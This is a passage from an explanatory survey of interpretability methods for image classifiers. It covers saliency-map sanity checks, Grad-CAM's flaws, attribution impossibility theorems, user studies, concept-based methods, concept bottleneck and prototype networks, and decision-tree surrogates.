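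The outline is still visible in the bottom row of the table because those methods multiply by the picture itself. In the stripe picture, the stripe's pixels have brightness 7 to 9 and the background at most 2. If we multiply every pixel by a random number between −1 and 1, the stripe will usually still stand out, even though no trained network was involved.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges catch people's attention. A heatmap of edges therefore tends to look plausible whether or not it reflects the network.

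Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of these tests depend on the task. In a standard picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. Similar heatmaps for the random and the trained network therefore do not show that the method is at fault.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the heatmaps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one task, the network had to label pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. It therefore passed the test on this task, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one of these methods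 to the other.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noisy heatmaps score well on the test. A method scores well when its heatmaps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, and two heatmaps of random dots are always dissimilar. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, which had done poorly on such tests, but they prove the point about noise mathematically.

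They also argue that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay largely the same when some of a network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, whether their weights are learned or random. The lake should therefore get a low score in both cases. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, randomising that layer may leave the class scores largely unchanged.

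Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with another, which covers the regions with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. On this second test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which nearly reversed the ranking from the randomisation test.

This criticism makes it hard to rule out a method by randomisation alone. It does not justify judging heatmaps by eye, since nobody in the dispute denies that a heatmap should depend on the network's weights. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because random dots pass it.

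### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but it can highlight parts of a picture that the network cannot use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom 54 of a picture's 224 rows of pixels, and found that Grad-CAM still highlights parts of those rows.

The network is a standard CNN in which all the weights leading out of the lower nine rows of the last feature maps are permanently set to zero. Each value in the upper five rows draws on a wide patch of the picture, so only 24% of the picture cannot affect the output. After training, the network was still reasonably accurate, with the correct label among its top five for 87.0% of test pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this change.

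Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, with one of them in the blocked zone. For one set they joined photographs, and for the other they used an image generator. They measured the strength of a heatmap as the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The table gives the strength inside the blocked zone as a percentage of the strength of the whole heatmap:

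| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

The correct figure is zero. Most of these methods do better than the 49% that a heatmap with the same score everywhere would get, but they are still far from correct. The worst variant, EigenCAM, got 52% and 56%.

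Grad-CAM can highlight a region that has no influence on the class score, because it gives each feature map a single weight and applies it at every position. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 at the top and 6 at the bottom, and the class score uses only the top value. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so Grad-CAM assigns 0.5 · 4 = 2 to the top and a higher score, 0.5 · 6 = 3, to the bottom.

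HiResCAM instead multiplies each value by its own gradient, which gives 4 and 0. This avoids the fault in the feature map, but enlarging the heatmap to fit the picture introduces another. The blocked rows make up almost two thirds of the feature map, so the enlarged heatmap is blank over the lower 61% of the picture, although the network can use more than half of that area.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and a single scoring layer. They block the lower half of the feature maps and draw the other weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive at every position where the picture is not completely black, including in the blocked half.

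The theorem describes networks before training, but the experiments suggest that training does not remove the problem, at least in a network of this type. Ordinary networks have no zone blocked by design, but their upper layers may still use some positions much less than others. Grad-CAM's averaging would hide this too.

### What the scores do not reveal about changes

People often look at a heatmap to find out what would happen if part of the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at predicting this. The theorems cover integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

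More generally, the theorems apply to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete in this sense if the scores φⱼ of all the features add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(baseline)].

This condition concerns only the sum of the scores, and does not mean that a reader could work out the output from them. A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. When a model adds up one function per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

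With a single feature, completeness already determines the score. Suppose that the feature has the value 1 and the baseline is 0. Three different models get the same score:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising *x* slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| The smaller of 4*x* and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| The smaller of 6*x* and 4 − 2*x* | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |

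The score depends on the whole path from the baseline to the input, while the user is asking only about changes at the input. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, or even that the output is sensitive to it. The plain gradient at 1 is 2, 0 or −2, which answers the user's question correctly for small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Whatever two behaviours near the input a user wants to tell apart, there are models that differ in exactly this way and give the feature the same score. For any test that uses only this score, they prove that

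specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability that the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability that it rules out a behaviour that is absent. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and the test is not guaranteed to do better.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black picture usually does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in the required way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. This is true of ReLU networks of moderate size but not of linear models, for which the scores are reliable.

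The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets and three collections of small images to test whether people could tell from the scores which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

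The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per picture. Few people would use a heatmap to judge a single pixel, so these results may exaggerate the problem for larger regions. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features. It does not cover occlusion or Grad-CAM, whose scores don't have to add up to a change in the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to test it. For the two dog models, a single run with only an ear would be enough, but real networks can require far more. Suppose that ten pixels form a watermark and the output cannot change faster than the input. To test whether 5% changes in these pixels can move the output by more than 1%, a user would need roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

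### Do heatmaps help people predict a network?

The most direct test of an explanation is whether people who have seen it can predict the model's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a CNN would recognise the cat or horse in a new photograph. For each prediction, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them, and half also saw LRP heatmaps of these examples.

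People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant, and heatmaps did not make people more confident.

Participants in the two groups together correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's successes, but only 46.9% of the cases where it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. They generally expected the network to be right more often than it was. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to compare these types of case. They also noticed that heatmaps for missed animals were of little use, because there was hardly any evidence to highlight. A rule could identify a missing snout as the condition that failed, which a heatmap can't do because it only marks regions of the image.

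The largest of these experiments gives a more favourable picture of heatmaps. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people, who studied a few photographs with a network's labels and then predicted its labels for new ones. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. There were three tasks:

- The husky and wolf task used a network that researchers had deliberately trained on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
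- The leaf task used two plant families that people without training can't easily tell apart.
- The fox task used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

These are the average shares of correct predictions over three tests:

| What people saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| A map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
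| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, helped significantly with the first two tasks. Grad-CAM helped most with the biased network. None of the six methods in the experiment helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues looked for an explanation of this failure and found that usefulness correlated strongly with how different the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Snow and grass look different, so someone who knows that the network uses the background can guess the rest. If the heatmaps for both foxes mark similar-looking regions, the viewer still has to work out which detail matters. The more faithful methods, as measured by deleting the highlighted pixels, were not the more useful ones, and the visual complexity of the heatmaps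 did not explain the failure either.

This fits the argument that heatmaps show which regions matter to a model's output but not what about those regions matters. However, the correlation is across only three tasks, and the fox task differs from the other two in other ways too.

### Do heatmaps help people catch errors?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use heatmaps to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In one experiment, people saw a photograph of a bird, a predicted species and the Grad-CAM heatmap for that prediction. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

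In another experiment, participants saw heatmaps for four candidate species, without the names, and had to choose the correct species. They were right 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The heatmaps for correct predictions evidently looked more convincing, but this is of little use to someone who needs to catch errors, because the heatmaps barely help them find the right answer when the network is wrong.

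These experiments used CNN designs from 2014 and 2015 or similar networks, and better heatmaps might have produced better results. Some newer studies with people measure something different. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether a heatmap contained enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the label. Such ratings cannot replace a prediction task, because Kim, Meister and colleagues found that people readily believe wrong predictions that come with a heatmap.

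In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at photographs with at least two objects and had to say which one the heatmap pointed to, a question with a right answer. This tests whether a heatmap shows location clearly, the task heatmaps suit best. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable to predict the network's next label.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria studied whether a computer could use heatmaps to catch errors without human involvement. They trained a CNN and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one hospital, then tested them there and at two others, in the United States and Vietnam. They evaluated 303,768 decisions for each model.

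For every decision, the study measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on a relevant part of the chest, and added this number to an error detector that already used the model's confidence. The detector's score was the area under the curve, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct decision. Adding the heatmap measure never raised the area under the curve by more than 0.011. For the CNN, a heatmap pattern that indicated correct decisions at one hospital indicated errors at another.

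Grad-CAM also hit the radiologist-marked finding in at most 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The heatmaps could still have been faithful, since the network may have used some other part of the X-ray. But a doctor who expects the highlighted area to contain the disease would often look in the wrong place.

### Where a location is enough

Sometimes a location is all that a user needs. If a heatmap marks the watermark on a photograph of a horse, the user does not need to know what the network recognised there, because a watermark should not affect the label. The same would be true of a marking that a hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. The biased husky network is another case, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy on it by 21 percentage points. Heatmaps that exposed a network's reliance on the faces and hairstyles of doctors and nurses were useful for the same reason.

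Such shortcuts can be hard to find without heatmaps, because a network that relies on watermarks may do well in every test if the test pictures have watermarks too. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) reports that heatmaps pooled over many pictures revealed reliance on backgrounds and watermarks even when accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture barely changed.

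Despite the criticism of heatmaps, Rudin accepts that they can help show which parts of an image a classifier does not use. If a heatmap shows that a skin cancer network gives no weight to the mole, the user has learned something important but still does not know how the network uses the rest of the picture.

This defence assumes that the heatmap is faithful, but the experiments with blocked networks show that it may not be. Grad-CAM can mark regions that the network ignores, and HiResCAM can leave out regions that the network uses. Occlusion can also miss pixels that matter, as it did at the top of the stripe in the toy network. A heatmap is therefore best used to suggest what to test. Someone who suspects a watermark can paste it onto other pictures, or remove it, and see whether the labels change.

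### Applying the four tests

A heatmap marks regions of a picture, which anyone can look at, but viewers have to put them into words themselves. Their descriptions are also limited to what a region can show. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, 83.9% of the features that people mentioned after seeing heatmaps were things that a heatmap can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps. Contrast and lighting can affect the output too, but they are properties of the whole picture, so heatmaps may draw attention away from them.

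Faithfulness varies by method and even by task, so users have to check it separately, which they don't need to do for a rule set.

Heatmaps are weakest on completeness. The two dog models have the same heatmap but different rules, so even a skilled reader could not work out the output from the heatmap alone. A more faithful or more detailed heatmap would not solve this, because the scores in the example were already exact.

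A heatmap applies to only one picture. A rule about prior offences applies unchanged to the next defendant, but someone who has seen a highlighted ear must find the ear in a new photograph, at another size and angle, and guess whether it matters as much there. Looking through thousands of heatmaps for a pattern is impractical. Hinns and Martens therefore divide pictures into named segments, such as the eyes of Chihuahuas, and use the heatmaps to calculate how much each segment matters across many pictures. The result covers many pictures and is expressed in words, provided that someone has named the segments. It can show that the eyes matter for "Chihuahua", but not which property of the eyes the network detects.

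## Can a convolutional network be interpreted in concepts instead?

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what the network recognised there. Training a shallow decision tree on raw pixels wouldn't solve this. The tree would be faithful, and anyone could trace a path through tests such as "is pixel 4,012 brighter than 0.6?" But readers would learn nothing from the path, because nobody has a word for what pixel 4,012 shows. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) uses the term "quasi-explanation" for an explanation whose terms are foreign to the subject it is about.

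Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built a soft decision tree that classifies pictures from their pixels. Each test applies a filter the size of the whole picture and gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf stores fixed probabilities for the labels, and the prediction comes from the leaf the picture is most likely to reach. The explanation is the series of filters on the path to that leaf, which can be displayed as pictures.

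On handwritten digits, some of these filters are readable. One of them separates 3s from 8s by checking the two areas that would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8. This works because the digits are centred and similar in size, so the same pixels usually show the same part of a digit. That isn't true of photographs in which the subject, such as a dog, can be anywhere in the image.

The tree is also less accurate than the network. A tree of depth eight labelled 94.45% of test digits correctly when trained on the true labels, compared with 99.21% for a convolutional network. Frosst and Hinton then trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, which raised its accuracy to 96.76%. Its error rate was still about four times the network's. They do not report how often the two models agreed, but given the models' accuracies, it must have been between 96.0% and 97.6%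 of the time.

A readable image model therefore needs named concepts as well as a simple form. Researchers have looked for such concepts inside trained networks and also designed networks to use them.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single units in a network correspond to concepts that people can name. A unit here is one filter and its feature map. They merged several collections of labelled photographs into one covering more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

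The method runs all the photographs through the network and finds the value that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the photograph, marks the positions above that value, and compares them with the pixels that people labelled, for example, "wheel". The score is

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas),

with both counts added up over the photographs. The program names the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

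This is a low threshold. If the unit marks 1,000 pixels and people labelled 1,000 pixels "wheel", an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, although about five would overlap by chance. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of named units but not how networks compare.

They also asked people to check the names given to units in AlexNet, an early network. In its last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by other people. In the first layer, people accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones. These figures include only units for which people had already agreed on a description, which were 194 of the 256 units in the last layer and 57 of the 96 in the first.

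Another experiment replaced the 256 values at each position in the last layer with random mixtures of them. This reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%. The network's output stays exactly the same if a following layer undoes the mixing, so two networks can compute the same function even though the units of one match many more concepts than those of the other.

A unit's name can still be wrong or irrelevant to the prediction. The program called one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and someone who trusted the program's name would not expect the unit to respond to window blinds. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection matched any unit. The paper also criticizes the method for not testing whether a unit affects the prediction. A unit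 may respond to wheels even if removing it would never change the label "car".

### Testing for a chosen concept

Kim and colleagues developed TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), a method that measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept the user chooses. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter for the label "zebra". We collect a few dozen pictures of striped things and some random pictures, run them all through the network, and record the values in one layer. We then train a linear classifier on these values to separate the two groups. The concept "striped" is represented by the vector *v*, which is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

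For a zebra picture *x*, the sensitivity to stripes is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*x*) · *v*,

where ∇*h*(*x*) is the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the values in the layer. Suppose the layer has only two values and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one picture is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. If the gradient for another picture is (1, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2, and the same step lowers the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity, so if 80 out of 100 are positive, it is 0.8.

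Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and accept the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they confirmed that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". A concept direction can also reveal unintended associations. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first.

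Unlike a heatmap, a TCAV score describes a whole class in terms of a concept the user chose. But it counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny effect on every zebra picture scores as highly as one with a large effect. It cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test, and no list of TCAV scores is enough to work out the network's label for a picture.

### Combining "where" and "what"

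*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces that a network sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. A heatmap marks the eyes in all three. The paper's method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), also shows which features the network detected there: large irises in the child, more of the white of the eye in the younger adult, and heavy wrinkles in the oldest person.

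CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers to the pixels. At a chosen layer, CRP passes back only one unit's share at a time, which produces a separate heatmap for each unit. In the two-input network used to compare heatmap methods, layer-wise relevance propagation gave *x*₁ a score of 6 and *x*₂ a score of −1. CRP splits these scores into 4 and −2 from the unit for *x*₁ − *x*₂, and 2 and 1 from the unit for *x*₁ + *x*₂. This shows that *x*₂ counts against the output through the first unit and in favour of it through the second.

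To find out what a unit stands for, the method searches a collection for the pictures in which the unit contributed most to the label, and crops them to the relevant part. A person then has to name what the pictures have in common. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mostly marked the head. CRP separated units that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and showed that the dotted plumage contributed most. They acknowledge that these names come from their subjective reading of the examples.

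*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming of concepts. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "yellow beak", and an image program tries to find and outline them in photographs. ConEx drops concepts that appear in fewer than 15% of a class's photographs or don't cover enough of the object. For each remaining concept, it computes a direction like the one in TCAV by taking the network's average values for that concept and subtracting its average values for the others. It then uses this direction and relevance propagation to draw a heatmap for the concept.

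ConEx then covers the concept and measures how much the probability of the label falls. If covering the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak gets a weight of (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the concept heatmaps. When the researchers revealed or deleted the highest-scoring regions step by step, these heatmaps predicted the effect on the network slightly better than the best of eight pixel-based methods.

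Elisha and colleagues also tested ConEx on 58 people. Each person saw photographs with one concept highlighted and had to find the best match among five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated with examples. These are the results for ConEx and two earlier methods that also find concepts automatically:

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
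| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

This is good evidence that people can recognise the concepts, but the study did not test whether they could predict the network's next label. It also had no group that saw only plain heatmaps, so it cannot show how much the concepts add to the heatmaps.

A more basic limitation is that the concept list comes from what a language model associates with the class, not from what the network learned. If a network recognised huskies by the snow behind them, "snow" would probably not make the list, because the attributes have to describe and cover the animal. A plain heatmap could expose such a shortcut more easily. Elisha and colleagues warn that biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations. For vision transformers, ConEx can rank concepts for a whole class but cannot yet locate them in a single picture.

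### Tracing circuits

Naming units does not explain how they work together. A circuit is a group of units in successive layers, plus the connections between them. If we can name a circuit's units and describe what its connections compute, we have something close to a rule.

The toy stripe network is small enough to trace completely. Let *a* be the strength of its strongest dark-to-bright edge and *b* the strength of its strongest bright-to-dark edge. The score for "stripe" is *a* + *b* − 30, and the score for "single edge" is *a* − *b*. The difference between them is 2*b* − 30, so *a* cancels out. Apart from ties, the whole network is equivalent to this rule:

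```
IF the strongest bright-to-dark edge is above 15  THEN stripe
Default: single edge
```

The rule is faithful and complete, and it shows a mistake that the unit names alone do not. A picture that is bright on the left half and dark on the right has only one edge, but *b* is 27, so the network labels it "stripe".

Achtibat and colleagues traced part of a circuit in VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, and named one of its units "animal on branch". In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, this unit's relevance came largely from units in lower layers that they named "wood (horizontal)", "brown, knobby", "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". This is more informative than a heatmap that highlights the bird on its perch.

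But the trace follows only the strongest connections for one photograph, and other combinations of lower units can activate the same unit. The layer has 512 units, each with 4,608 weights. Describing every unit in full, as we did for the stripe network, would make the explanation far too long to read.

### Networks that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), first predicts named concepts from the picture and then predicts the label from those concepts. The second step can be a readable rule, such as "IF ear AND snout THEN dog". The first step is usually a convolutional network, so the model does not show how it recognised the ear.

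*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares two ways to train such a model. In independent training, the second step learns from the true concepts, although it will later receive predicted probabilities instead. In joint training, both steps learn together by minimising the errors in the concepts and the labels.

Users can also correct the concepts. If the model misses a dog's snout, a user can change that concept to "present", and the model updates the label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* gives examples where correcting one concept fixed a wrong prediction. But in one jointly trained model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. This suggests that the concept scores contained information beyond the concepts they were named after.

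A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose a model must distinguish two breeds of dog, but its only concepts are "ear" and "snout", which both breeds have. Joint training might produce an ear score of 0.90 for one breed and 0.95 for the other. A reader would take both scores to mean that an ear is present, while the second step, which predicts the breed from the scores, uses the difference between them. Researchers call this leakage. The explanation "it has an ear and a snout" would then be readable but would leave out the difference used to choose the breed.

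Rounding every score to 0 or 1 keeps the scores from carrying this surplus information but can reduce accuracy. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with rounded concepts start out far less accurate than the paper's own models and improve much more slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts. The paper instead adds a training penalty to reduce the surplus information. Accuracy then rose steadily as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts.

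*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses both right and deliberately wrong corrections. If a model relies on its concepts, right corrections should help it and wrong ones should harm it. Models that scored higher on the study's measure of concept quality responded more strongly in both directions. The study presents this as consistent with these models bypassing their concepts less, but not as a direct measurement of leakage.

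A model may also lack a concept that it needs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) created a task with artificial robots and left the shape of their feet off the concept list. Three of the models it tested can pass extra information from the picture to the label, so they could in principle have made up for the missing concept. But even when the researchers corrected all the listed concepts perfectly, none of the three beat an ordinary network. One of them had encoded the foot shape internally but made little use of it. When a program had generated the concept list, corrections sometimes made the models less accurate.

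### Comparing parts with examples

Prototype networks use example pictures instead of a list of concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called ProtoPNet, which learns from labelled pictures without labels for parts. In an example explanation from Rudin and colleagues, a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like a stored sparrow's head and its wing bars look like stored wing bars.

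*Human-aligned Deep Learning* describes how a convolutional network first turns the picture into a seven-by-seven grid with a list of numbers at each position. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network measures the squared distance between the prototype and the list at every position, and converts small distances into high similarity scores. To make a prototype visible, the program replaces it with the closest patch from a training picture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains that, to produce the final label, the network multiplies each prototype's similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

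This final sum is part of the prediction, so it is faithful to the model where a separate explanation might not be. Chen and colleagues also found that the network was about as accurate as a similar one without prototypes.

The weak point in ProtoPNet's explanations is the claim that a particular part of the picture resembles the prototype. ProtoPNet enlarges its seven-by-seven similarity map and lays it over the picture as if each position depended only on the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network each position depends on a much larger area. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) found that existing prototype networks respond to the entire image, contrary to what their heatmaps suggest. A match shown on the head may therefore depend partly on the background. The paper's own version limits how much of the picture each position can depend on.

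Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that the prototypes also usually repeat the same concepts, so a class may have several prototypes for the head and none for the wings. To avoid this, they cluster the features from a large pretrained vision model and derive a different part from each cluster.

Even an accurate match does not show how two heads look alike. A reader who sees them side by side has to guess whether the match was based on colour, shape or pattern, just as with a heatmap.

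### Trees on top of learned concepts

If a network supplies concepts, a decision tree can combine them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, first changed the network, because an ordinary filter usually responds to a mixture of parts and textures. They added a training penalty that pushes each filter in the top layer to respond at one place in the picture or not at all. This favours parts such as heads over textures, which tend to repeat across a picture. A person then assigned each filter to an animal part.

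For each picture, the method approximates the class score as a weighted sum of the filters' responses, which shows how much each part contributed. In a typical explanation, a head filter contributes 2.32% and a feet filter 0.72%. To build the tree, the program starts with one leaf per training picture and repeatedly merges groups with similar weights. The tree therefore runs from a few general patterns of reasoning at the top to many specific ones at the bottom.

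These are results for VGG-16 on 30 kinds of animal, with a separate network and tree for each kind. The networks themselves were right for 96.7% of pictures. The match compares each filter's contribution according to the tree with its contribution in the network, and 1 would be perfect:

| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Match with the network's reasons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
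| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |

With about five nodes, the tree is small enough to read and nearly as accurate as the network, but it matches the network's reasons poorly. Increasing it to 400 nodes improves the match but makes the tree too large to read in full. Zhang and colleagues state that the tree is only an approximate explanation, because the filters represent parts only roughly and each node ignores the less important filters.

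A person also cannot work through this tree by hand, as they could with the loan tree, because choosing a branch for a new picture requires the network's gradient for that picture.

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) uses an ordinary decision tree. Its method, TreeICE, breaks down the last feature maps of an unmodified network into a small number of recurring patterns, usually about 15. Each pattern gets one score per picture, and the tree tests these scores. The patterns have no names, so the tree illustrates each one with five photographs in which it is strong. A reader might see five yellow-bodied birds at the top of the tree and take the left branch if the new bird is yellow too.

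Mutahar and Miller compared the tree with an earlier surrogate that adds up the same patterns with weights. They used photographs of 4 to 14 bird species at a time. The table gives averages over all the settings:

| Model | Agreement with the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 97.75% |
| Weighted sum | 88.93% | 88.50% |
| Tree | 78.71% | 78.67% |

Seventy people were then asked to predict the network's label for six pictures, each with four possible species. People with the tree were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for people with the weighted sum. They were also more confident, although both groups took about the same time. The tree was therefore easier to use correctly, even though it imitates the network less well on average.

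The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much the tree helped overall. The network was also nearly always right about the species, so people could succeed by matching the bird to the example photographs, without learning anything specific about the network.

### Must a surrogate be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations by surrogate models "must be wrong" somewhere, because a surrogate that agreed with the network on every input could replace it. A surrogate that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Someone who does not know which cases these are cannot fully trust any of the explanations, or the network itself. TreeICE does badly by this standard, since its trees disagreed with the network on about one picture in five.

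One option is to use the surrogate itself as the model, as Frosst and Hinton do with their soft tree. Its explanations then describe the model that makes the decision, but the tree is less accurate than the network. Mutahar and Miller suggest that their tree could also work alone if they trained it on the true labels. But it would still need the network's convolutional layers to compute the patterns, so only the last step would be readable.

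Another reply is that users can detect the disagreements. A hospital with both models could run each scan through both and withhold the explanation when the labels differ. At 90% agreement, nine in ten patients would still get an explanation. This answers the objection about wrong labels but not the one about wrong reasons. Two models can agree on a label for different reasons, as in Rudin's example of a surrogate that uses race to imitate a model that does not use it.

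In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of replacing a random forest with a simpler model, on 67 real data sets and 11 simulated tasks. The methods that best reproduced the forest's predictions were not always the ones that used the same variables. On simulated tasks with categories, selecting the most typical tree from the forest came closest to the forest's use of variables, while a different method did best overall on the real data. They concluded that similar predictions alone are not enough to explain a model. The study did not include image networks, but this conclusion should apply to them too.

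Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, agree that simple surrogates usually imitate modern networks poorly, and they avoid fitting one. A ReLU network divides its possible feature maps into regions with flat boundaries. Their method selects a few of these boundaries to enclose as many similar pictures with the same label as possible. The selected boundaries come from the network itself and apply to many pictures at once. But they are formulas over thousands of unnamed values, so Lam and colleagues display them as heatmaps, which again show the reader which parts of a picture matter but not what concepts those parts represent.

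Rudin does not object to surrogates themselves, but suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can be useful even if it has exceptions. A tree that agrees with the network 79% of the time may be good enough for a zoologist who wants a general idea of how the network sorts birds, but it would be a poor basis for telling a patient why a network detected a tumour.

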